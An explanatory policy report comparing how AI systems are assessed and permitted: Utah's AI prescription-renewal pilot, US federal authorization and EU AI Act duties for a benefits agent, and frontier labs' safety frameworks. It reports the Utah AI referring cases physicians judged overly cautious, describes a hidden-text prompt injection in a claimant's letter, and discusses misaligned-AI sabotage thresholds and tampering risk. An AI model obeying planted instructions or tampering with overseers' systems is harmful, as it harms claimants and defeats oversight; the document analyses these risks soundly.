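In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewers agreed with 91% of its recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They judged 31% of its referrals overly cautious.

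A second physician then reviewed the recommendations that the first had not accepted. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This method favours the AI, because nobody reviewed the 91% that the first physician had accepted, so a second opinion could raise the figure but never lower it. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is a fairer comparison, though doctors who agree may be making the same mistake.

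A more basic problem with all of these figures is that the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't know their kidneys were failing, the AI and the physician would both approve the drug, and the case would count as agreement. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, who say that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

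The calculation assumed a clean record, but the later figures, which journalists obtained and Nonalgorithmic summarises, include 13 renewals that two physicians both flagged for safety concerns. If these were among the fewer than 600 that the AI completed, the rate is above 2%, or more than five in 250. A flag does not mean that a patient was injured. Doctronic has claimed no adverse events, and the disagreements it reported to the state in the early months rated no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk".

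Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's data for the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, also reports that outside testers found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the AI. Officials thought the AI's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but they did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

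### The FDA's absence

Doctronic's executives regard renewing prescriptions as part of the practice of medicine, which American states regulate. Bressman (2026) argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that the software meets the definition of a device in the FDA's guidance. Public Citizen, a consumer group, quotes a similar view from the New England Journal of Medicine and a warning that if the FDA doesn't act, "nothing will happen".

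An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press (2026) that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Bressman notes that a bill in Congress would let AI prescribe with a state's approval, which suggests that current law doesn't clearly allow it.

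The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Doctors practise medicine with scanners and infusion pumps, which are still devices, and Utah can decide who may prescribe without settling whether the software needs federal clearance. But because the FDA has not acted, no one has had to show beforehand how well the AI renews prescriptions. Bressman wants national competency standards and a form of licensing for AI, because a device reviewer can't test a program that converses about any illness with a short list of tasks.

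### Objections from physicians

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking for the immediate suspension of the programme, which the board had learned of only after it went live. The members argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps. The board's chair told the Associated Press that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

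The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it didn't address the board's concern about the later phases. The Department of Commerce also pointed out that it had consulted medical professionals before the launch and could modify or cancel the pilot.

The American College of Physicians (2026) objected more strongly in June, arguing that agreement with physicians doesn't by itself show that the AI is safe to work alone. It asked for independent evidence on whether the AI misses important problems or treats some groups of patients worse. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. The agreement rate could be equally high whether physicians check the AI's proposals carefully or hardly at all.

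Supporters reply that ordinary renewals are less careful than the critics imply. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes clinics where a covering doctor works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The memorandum also cites an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicine.

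Ordinary care is the right comparison, but the state hasn't measured how Doctronic compares with it. According to the memorandum itself, a patient's full medical record matters most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for. The figure for deaths is also hard to use. Doctronic's co-founder attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. Even if that is right, people who skip their medicine differ from those who take it in other ways that affect survival, and a cheap renewal won't help someone who stopped because of side effects.

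Officials considered requiring access to the patient's record. They rejected this partly because 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access to the service. They recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note why any patient declines. They also argued that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposed blood tests and physician visits for patients taking any of four listed drugs, three blood thinners and a diuretic. It also proposed dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The Associated Press reports that the state has since removed a drug of that kind.

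### Liability and changes

The agreement preserves the legal remedies of anyone whom the AI harms, and Doctronic must cover the state's losses from any claims. But the company's own terms of service denied that a doctor–patient relationship existed, disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Under that cap, a patient who had a serious bleed after an unsuitable renewal could be limited to $200.

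In May the Office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and exempting renewals from the cap, and its presentation to the board listed updated terms among the improvements. An August paper in JAMA Internal Medicine found that the terms still denied the relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, but the insurance helps a patient only if the terms allow the claim to succeed.

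The agreement is also weak on changes to the software. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that physicians have found it overcautious. The renewals reviewed so far came from the cautious version. A more permissive version would approve the borderline cases that the old one sent to physicians, but the agreement does not require it to return to phase one. The state's office has said it is in no hurry for the system to become less cautious. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford, who sits on the state's advisory group, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received.

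| Question | DERM in Europe | Doctronic in Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the finding? | A notified body | Nobody before launch; Doctronic's physicians and state volunteers review results |
| Who grants the permission? | The health service or hospital | The state's AI office, with the licensing division |
| What evidence links the two? | Accuracy in clearing lesions and catching cancers | Agreement with physicians, with no pass mark |
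| What happens when the system or its use changes? | The notified body reviews significant changes | The state must approve changes to the proposal in writing; a software change doesn't restart the phases |
| Who can withdraw the permission? | The hospital can restore a second reading; the notified body can withdraw the certificate | The state, at any time and for any reason |

### What would justify removing the doctor

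Doctronic could produce much better evidence without needing many more patients or putting any at risk. Independent physicians could judge a sample of renewals using each patient's full record, before they see what the AI recommended. The full record would reveal problems the AI never asked about, and judging first would keep the physicians from simply deferring to the AI. Testers could also add invented patients with rare drug interactions, enough to measure how often the AI catches them.

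To find out whether patients do better, the state would need to track their outcomes. It could offer the service to randomly chosen eligible patients and compare their hospital visits, missed doses and overdue blood tests with those of patients who renew in the usual way. If the AI did no worse than a rushed clinic and more people stayed on their medicine, requiring a physician to approve every renewal would be hard to defend.

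The state need not set the same rule for all 192 drugs. A wrong renewal of vitamin E rarely hurts anyone, so 250 clean reviews might be enough to let the system renew it without a physician. For apixaban, a blood thinner, the state could require a recent kidney test and a physician's approval however good the system's record becomes. In the third phase, reviewers could read every blood-thinner renewal and very few vitamin renewals, instead of sampling 5–10% of renewals across the whole list.

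The state will soon have to make similar decisions about other products. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that three more companies have pilots and that two large health systems have signed on. Officials have asked the medical board, which learned of the first pilot after its launch, to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

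## US federal agencies and the EU AI Act: what the user must decide about an approved product

Governments often buy software that someone else has already assessed, but they still have to decide how to use it. In the United States, a named official must accept the security risk, and the agency has further duties if the software's output determines something important about people. In the European Union, the AI Act divides duties between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it, but these duties don't apply yet.

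An invented example illustrates both the US federal rules and the EU AI Act. A benefits office buys an AI agent that sorts disability claims. The agent runs on a commercial cloud service, reads each application and labels it likely eligible, likely ineligible or incomplete. For the first year, its labels are advisory and a caseworker decides every claim. The office then wants the agent to grant and refuse claims without a caseworker.

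### Certification and accreditation

American agencies used to have separate names for assessing a system and approving its use. Certification was a technical assessment of the system's security controls, such as passwords, encryption and backups. Accreditation was a senior official's decision to authorise the system to operate and explicitly accept the risk to the organisation and to individuals. Howard's *Glossary* quotes this definition of accreditation from NIST, the federal standards institute that writes the government's security guidance.

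The two steps could have different outcomes. An official could refuse a system with good controls because the data was too sensitive, or accept one with known weaknesses because people would go unpaid without it. The assessor could describe the weaknesses but had no authority to decide whether the need for the system outweighed them.

NIST later renamed the two steps but kept them separate. By 2008 "authorization" was in the title of a NIST draft, *Guide for Security Authorization of Federal Information Systems*, which led to *Special Publication 800-37 Revision 1* (2010). The next revision, *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), calls the technical step an assessment. The assessor reports whether the controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". A senior manager, the authorizing official, then decides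 whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### What the authorizing official signs

The document is an authorization to operate, or ATO. Before signing it, the official reviews the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports, and a list of known weaknesses with plans for fixing them. The official can take advice but can't delegate the acceptance of risk to anyone else in the organisation.

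In the IRS's model letter, *Authorization to Operate / Attestation of Security Assessment*, the official states that they have reviewed the results, finds the risk acceptable, and authorises the application "in its existing environment". The letter then has a space for limits and restrictions.

According to NIST, an official can use the authorization letter to, for example, limit the number of users or the hours of use, switch off some functions, or require extra logging. The authorization normally has an expiry date, though regular reviews can replace the date if the agency monitors the system well enough. The official can rescind the authorization if the agency breaks its terms or lets the monitoring lapse. A new official who takes over must review the file and personally accept the risk.

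The official could set a condition that the benefits agent may label claims but not change their status in the payment system. The framework does not require the official to include this condition. If the letter just authorises "the claims system", it does not specify how much the agent may do alone.

### One assessment for many agencies

Many agencies use the same cloud services, and FedRAMP, a programme within the General Services Administration, lets them share the security evidence. *FedRAMP Codified* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, cites reports that a provider often needed six to 12 months and more than $500,000 to complete the process. If 20 agencies each demanded a review on that scale, the provider would spend over $10 million on 20 examinations of the same servers, and many small companies would give up on government work.

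The White House budget office, OMB, argues for reuse in its *FedRAMP Policy Memo*, which says the programme's main purpose is to help agencies choose and adopt cloud services with suitable safeguards. Sharing the evidence also leaves an agency's security staff more time to check what nobody else can, such as how the agency has configured the service.

In December 2022, Congress gave legal force to the reuse of security assessments. Under the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, the assessment in a FedRAMP package "shall be presumed adequate for use in an agency authorization to operate". An agency therefore needs a reason to ask for more evidence, but it still decides whether to authorize the product. It also remains responsible for its own information security, and its head can add requirements where there is a "demonstrable need". Congress set the section to lapse in December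 2027.

Sharing an assessment also means sharing its mistakes. Suppose a service has a serious flaw, and the original assessors had a 10% chance of missing it. If 20 agencies take the package on trust, a missed flaw reaches all of them. Now suppose each agency gives the package a light reading that has only a 10% chance of catching the flaw. If the readings are independent, the chance that all 20 miss it is

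0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

so the chance that the flaw escapes everyone falls from 10% to about 1.2%. Twenty brief reviews can therefore add a lot to one thorough one, provided that agencies do them and pass on what they find.

In a January 2026 proposal, FedRAMP reported that agency security officials sometimes adopted a service "without even reviewing the materials" because they mistakenly believed that FedRAMP or another agency was overseeing its security for them. Providers often thought a "FedRAMP authorization" was permission for the whole government, and federal employees often believed they could use any authorised service without their agency's involvement.

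In May 2026 FedRAMP relabelled every authorization on its public list as a certification, according to its change log, FedRAMP (2026). The government had dropped the word "certification" from its own security process more than a decade earlier, and brought it back to keep people from mistaking evidence about a service's security for permission to use it. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that classes A to D have also replaced the old ratings of low, moderate and high. An agency has to rate its own system separately, and using the same words for both had made the two ratings look like one. The new classes describe how much assurance information an agency gets and how often, so a higher class doesn't necessarily mean a safer service.

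The new rules took effect on 4 July 2026, and FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) makes them mandatory for everyone from 1 January 2027. Under FedRAMP's rules for agencies (2026), agencies must complete their own authorization for any system that uses a certified service. They can demand extra material from the provider only if the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. FedRAMP's guidance on using certified services says that agencies should authorize the agency system that uses a cloud service, with that system's particular data, settings and connections, and never the service by itself.

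The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) memo *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification* (July 2026) tells cloud providers that they should be ready to supply security and privacy documents after winning a contract. VA then decides for itself whether the service can operate in its environment.

### After the certificate

FedRAMP is also replacing its older method, which relied mainly on a review of paperwork at one point in time. Under the new method, called 20x, providers have to keep demonstrating the current state of their security. The programme granted the first full Class C certification under 20x in November 2026 and will stop accepting applications under the older method in June 2027.

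Agencies still have to read what the providers send. FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* states that the programme is not an oversight or enforcement body, and cites a March 2026 report by the government's inspectors general that found many agencies were failing to meet their duties for cloud services. A service can stay listed as certified even when no federal body is monitoring it. FedRAMP's *Agency Authorization Path* provides for a warning on the listing in that case, but a buyer who looks only for the word "certified" could easily miss it.

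The provider can make many changes without asking first. In 2025 FedRAMP proposed dropping the presumption that every significant change needs prior federal approval, arguing that agencies should expect a cloud service to improve continuously. This makes sense for security patches, because waiting for permission leaves a known vulnerability unfixed. It suits a new language model less well, because a model update could leave the service's security intact and still change which disability claims the agent labels ineligible.

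The benefits office could keep 1,000 claims that experienced caseworkers have already decided, run the agent on them after each update, and examine every claim whose label changes. It would learn far more about the update from those claims than from the provider's security report.

### What a secure host leaves out

Security evidence shows, for example, how the provider protects medical records, who can log in, and how quickly the provider fixes security flaws. This evidence is essential in a benefits system, but it does not show whether the agent interprets a doctor's letter correctly.

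Suppose the office receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 80,000 are valid, and the agent labels 3% of the valid ones likely ineligible. That is

80,000 × 0.03 = 2,400

wrong labels. If caseworkers catch three-quarters of them, the office wrongly refuses 600 people. If the agent decides alone, it wrongly refuses 2,400. In neither case has anyone stolen data or taken a server offline, and the cloud provider's certificate is equally accurate in both.

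Some failures involve both security and decision quality. A claimant could upload a medical letter with hidden text instructing the agent to approve the claim, and the agent could follow that instruction even if the host is well defended against intruders. The office would have to test for this in its own configuration, and it could limit the damage by giving the agent's account no access to payments.

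Agencies could share evidence about the agent too, but other agencies could use less of it. A result is less reliable for another agency the more it depends on the decision the agent is making. If one agency shows that the agent reads scanned forms accurately, another with similar forms can skip those tests. But the tests are weak evidence of how well the agent would handle a benefit with different eligibility rules, or claimants who have different illnesses and write in different languages.

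### American rules for high-impact AI

OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers what security reviews leave out. It requires agencies to have minimum risk practices in place before they use certain kinds of AI, as did its predecessor under President Biden. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both memos to the same decade of advocacy by researchers, industry and civil society groups.

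Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. The areas covered include civil rights, privacy, health and safety, and access to housing, credit, employment and other programmes (ML Strategies, 2025). According to the National Law Review's summary, the agency must test high-impact AI before deployment and assess its likely effects. It must also train staff to oversee the AI, make human intervention possible and offer affected people a remedy or an appeal.

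The high-impact category applies to a use of AI, not to a product, so the same agent could be high-impact in one office and not in another. An agent that only set aside applications with missing pages would probably fall outside the category. An agent that labels claims likely ineligible is different, even if a caseworker signs each refusal. A caseworker who handles 140 claims in a seven-hour day has three minutes for each, too little time to read a medical file. The label would then be the main basis for many decisions, so the office should meet the requirements from the first year, not only when the caseworkers leave.

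Removing the caseworkers still requires new evidence. As with Doctronic, a good test would be a trial in which people decide the same cases without seeing the AI's answers. Appeals are a poor substitute. If one wrongly refused claimant in ten appealed, only 240 of the 2,400 errors would come to light, and hardly anyone appeals a payment they shouldn't have received.

OMB's memo requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that isn't performing properly, and to stop using it if they can't reduce the risk enough. FedScoop reported that agencies had a year to document that they were following the required practices or stop using the AI. The memo also lets agencies waive requirements, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that they must now disclose the waivers publicly.

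The memo sets no maximum error rate, so each agency decides what level of performance is good enough for its own programme. This is understandable, since one limit could hardly suit both disability benefits and airport screening. But it also means that an office under pressure to clear a backlog sets the standard for the tool it would use to do so.

An agency could have a valid ATO and a complete impact assessment even if neither states that the agent may refuse a claim on its own. NIST's rules for reopening an authorization might not require the agency to settle that question. They apply to changes likely to affect security or privacy, such as new business functions and new ways of processing information. Giving the agent access to the payment system would clearly count. But if the agent only began sending refusal letters through a connection it already had, a security officer could reasonably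 conclude that nothing relevant had changed.

The simplest remedy is to write the limit into the authorization letter. FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization* advises that an authorization identify the approved use, the restrictions and the conditions for continued use. If the letter permits "recommendations to a caseworker", the programme manager can't let the agent decide claims without going back to the official who signed it.

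### The supplier's mark and the user's duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. The provider, the company that supplies the system under its own name, must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. It then carries out a conformity assessment, signs a declaration that the system complies and applies the CE mark.

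This assessment is broader than FedRAMP's because it covers accuracy as well as security. But under Article 43, the provider of a benefits system does the assessment itself, without the outside body that examines a medical device such as DERM. The CE mark on a benefits agent would record the provider's own finding, so it wouldn't be certification as ISO defines it.

Article 26 requires the office, as the deployer, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The office must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator.

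Under the Act, the provider must design the system so that a person can understand its output, disregard it and stop the system, and the deployer must assign someone to do this. That person also needs enough time to review each case, because even a well-designed override button is little use if the office allows only three minutes per claim.

Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first use, the deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who could be affected, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system, and how people can complain. It sends the results to the regulator. A deployer can rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, but as in the United States, the usefulness of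 that assessment depends on how similar the claimants and decisions are.

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation took effect on 27 July and moved the start for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. The benefits agent is a stand-alone system, so until then a European office can lawfully use such an agent without an AI Act CE mark, although data protection law and national benefits law still apply.

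| Question | US federal agency | EU public authority, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the finding? | FedRAMP, about the cloud service; the agency, about its own system and the AI | The provider, about its own product |
| Who grants the permission? | The agency's authorizing official, for the system as a whole | The authority itself, within the provider's instructions |
| What evidence links the two? | The security package, tests of the AI and an impact assessment | The conformity assessment, the instructions and the rights assessment |
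| What happens when the system or its use changes? | A significant security or privacy change can reopen the authorization | A new purpose requires a new conformity assessment |
| Who can withdraw the permission? | The authorizing official; the agency must also stop AI that doesn't comply | The authority can stop using it; a regulator can order it off the market |

### When the adviser becomes the decision-maker

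Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Suppose the instructions for the benefits agent state that it recommends decisions for a trained caseworker to make. If the office reconfigures it to refuse claims automatically, it has changed the purpose that the provider assessed, and Article 25 treats the office as the provider. The office would have to carry out its own conformity assessment, write the technical documentation, sign a declaration and take legal responsibility for the result.

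The Act exempts from its high-risk rules some tools that do narrow or preparatory tasks, such as checking whether an application is complete. An office that extends such a tool to judging eligibility also becomes its provider, because the tool is then high-risk. The exemption does not cover tools that profile people. An agent that evaluates claimants' health or finances to predict their eligibility would almost certainly be profiling them, so the supplier could not avoid the high-risk rules by calling it an adviser.

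An office in this position would need evidence about software it didn't build. The original supplier normally has to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, but not if it clearly ruled out turning the product into a high-risk system. The office could then be responsible for evidence it has no way to get. Most offices would do better to ask the supplier to extend the product's intended purpose and assess the agent for making decisions on its own.

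The retailer with the refund agent lacked this rule, under which anyone who widens an agent's authority beyond what the supplier assessed must justify doing so. The justification may still be weak, because whoever makes the change assesses their own work, and a supplier has an interest in finding that its product can do more.

| Document | While the agent advises | Once the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
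| US: FedRAMP package | Describes the host's security | Stays the same unless the service changes |
| US: security plan and assessment | Cover access to claim files | Must add and test any new access, such as to payments |
| US: authorization letter | Permits only recommendations, if the official wrote that limit in | Needs new terms and the official's signature |
| US: AI impact assessment and tests | Cover the agent with a caseworker | Must cover the agent alone, and how claimants reach a person |
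| EU: instructions, technical file and declaration | State that a caseworker decides | Need a new purpose and a new conformity assessment |
| EU: rights assessment | Describes caseworkers' oversight | Must describe the new risks, oversight and complaints process |
| EU: notice to claimants | Explains that AI assists | Should explain that AI decides |

### Caseworkers who approve everything

The rule on changed purposes could also encourage offices to keep the agent as an adviser in name only. If caseworkers gradually stop reading the files and accept every label, the office would be failing in its duty of oversight. But it probably wouldn't become the provider, because Article 25 requires a modification and nobody has altered the software or its instructions.

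European data protection law depends more on how a system is used in practice. It restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score could itself be an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to give someone a loan. By the same reasoning, a benefits office whose caseworkers nearly always follow the agent's label may already be making automated decisions.

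The office can find out by mixing 20 deliberately wrong labels a month in with the agent's own, and correcting any that caseworkers miss before a letter goes out. At the catch rate assumed earlier, caseworkers would spot about 15. If they spot only five, and catch the agent's real mistakes at the same rate, the office is wrongly refusing 1,800 people a year instead of 600.

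## Frontier AI companies: risk classifications, release and internal use

The supplier of a benefits agent decides what to build, and the office decides how to use it. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, make both decisions themselves. They test a model for dangerous abilities, choose its safeguards, decide who gets access to it, and are usually its first users.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding whether to release a model or use it internally. Each framework sets thresholds for abilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as helping people with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. When a model crosses a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards or argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A higher classification indicates greater danger, so it makes release or internal use harder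 to justify, whereas a certificate usually counts in a product's favour.

### Anthropic and Model 2

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. The original 2023 policy had stricter written terms. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

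The policy has four thresholds. One concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

| Danger | What crosses the threshold | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Filters on dangerous answers, exemptions for trusted users, security controls |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | A model that can replace the rare specialist a well-funded team would need | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use |
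| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Enough access, trust and ability to make serious sabotage plausible | Publish the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk |
| Automated research | AI that can replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or that doubles the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical AI development, test alignment, improve security |

The threshold for automated research is hard to measure. In Anthropic's example, developers increase their computing power by a factor of three and the efficiency of their algorithms by a factor of three in a normal year. The effective increase is

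3 × 3 = 9

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, which is 9 × 9, or 81.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI must double the pace of progress compared with the past, not only compared with what people would have achieved without it. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year, and AI tools brought it back up to its earlier 9. The tools would have doubled the pace, since 9 is 3 × 3, but the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, and it reasons that a steady pace could well stay steady. The test seems reasonable for that purpose, but a company could hand over much of its research to AI agents without meeting it.

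In February, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic has since applied the policy to a more capable model, known only as Model 2. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Model 2 surpasses Claude Mythos 5, the company's strongest named model at the time, and that staff used it heavily to write software and automate engineering. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers both models and makes eight claims to argue that the risk from misalignment is acceptable. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that Anthropic has considered the right threats.

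This is close to the safety case California asks driverless-car makers for. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument. The review may catch mistakes, but it can hardly count as independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

Recent security incidents led Anthropic to raise its rating, from "very low" to "low", of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic continued to use Model 2 heavily inside the company at the higher rating, while the public had no access to it.

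The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy as a result. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The board and the Trust must both approve the assessment if it relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies are already creating.

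The extra approval makes sense because every company can use the same argument to justify continuing. If five companies each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave four-fifths of the danger in place, so all five continue and the total stays at five points.

Anthropic promises to delay in some circumstances. If its models cross the automated-research threshold and it has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every rival at that level has strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. It makes no firm promise for the case where a rival is close behind and careless, when commercial pressure would be greatest, although it would "strongly consider" pausing there too.

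### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model rated "Critical" could create new routes to severe harm, so the safeguards must also cover its development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

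Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before from a few days of tests and the views of experts. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described plans to secure its research environments, monitor more of its models' written reasoning and expand its alignment research. The new monitoring used about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

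OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that by 1 September the company was sure the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company required stronger safeguards for Astra, and in November it introduced an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Under the framework, OpenAI could therefore release a model with the highest risk rating, but the rating determined what it had to do first.

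The 2025 framework had not specified which safeguards a Critical model would need. It required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified them, so OpenAI had to work out the standard when it already had a model that would need to meet it. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, knows the limit on engine shutdowns before it applies for ETOPS approval. In OpenAI's defence, nobody could have written a detailed standard in 2025 for abilities that no model yet had. But a company in this position has a strong incentive to choose a standard it can meet soon, which is a good reason to have someone else approve the standard.

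OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the decision publicly, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

OpenAI's framework handles changes better than California's driverless-car rules. It calls for a new assessment when an update brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability, or when OpenAI deploys a model in a way the earlier assessment no longer fits. It also covers important agents that only OpenAI's staff use. Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, but the latest version OpenAI has published is from April 2025.

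### Google DeepMind and Gemini

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold below each level, so that it has time to prepare.

Gemini 2.5 Pro went through this process in 2025, under an earlier version of the framework. Its results crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but didn't reach the critical level. Google could still release the model, and did, but the alert led it to speed up work on safeguards in case the next version went further.

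Google DeepMind (2025) describes reviewing the safety case for a model that reaches a critical level before any public launch. It extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. The company itself explicitly decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so it has less need for a formal exception.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the new version's higher security standard, which addresses insiders and well-funded criminals. The analysis also finds the governance section thin and the framework still reliant on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

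| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the finding? | Its own experts | Its own staff and Safety Advisory Group | Its own staff |
| Who grants the permission? | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | The company's leadership | Internal reviewers and managers |
| What evidence links the two? | A written case that the benefits justify the risks | Capability tests and evidence that the safeguards are sufficient | Early-warning tests, and a safety case at critical levels |
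| What happens when the system or its use changes? | A new analysis if the risk is significantly greater | A new assessment after a large gain in ability or a significant change in deployment | Further tests as models improve |
| Who can withdraw the permission? | The company, or the European Commission within the EU | The same | The same |

None of the frameworks specifies how much autonomy a model may have at each risk classification. A finding that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon is equally true whether the model answers questions in a chat window or rewrites the company's own code overnight. Anthropic's policy comes closest, because it requires the company's public risk reports to cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, but this requirement doesn't limit what the model may do. Outside the company, customers choose most of the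 permission settings for the agents they use.

### Different rules for different users

A company can offer the same model to different people on different terms. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could find severe software flaws by itself, to selected organisations for defensive use and did not release it to the public. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so this restriction went beyond what the model's risk classification required.

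Restricting access to a model reduces the risk of misuse partly because users are vetted and partly because there are fewer of them. Suppose one user in 10,000 would use a model to attack someone. A release to a million people would reach about 100 attackers. Even without vetting, a release to 5,000 people would have about a 39% chance of reaching at least one. Some risk remains because an attacker could steal a trusted user's account.

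Looser filters for vetted users are useful because attackers and defenders often begin with the same request. Someone who wants to repair a flaw has to find it first, so a filter that blocks the search stops defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic's policy therefore allows exemptions for trusted users. In earlier plans for these exemptions, the company proposed to assess how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial its intended use would be. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, works on a similar principle and asks security professionals to verify their identity.

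Government testers may get the least restricted access. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes tests of Mythos 5 in July in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model internet access while its normal safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Testers need such access to learn what a model can do, but a model without its safeguards is effectively a different system from the one the public uses, so it needs its own permission and its own limits on what it can reach.

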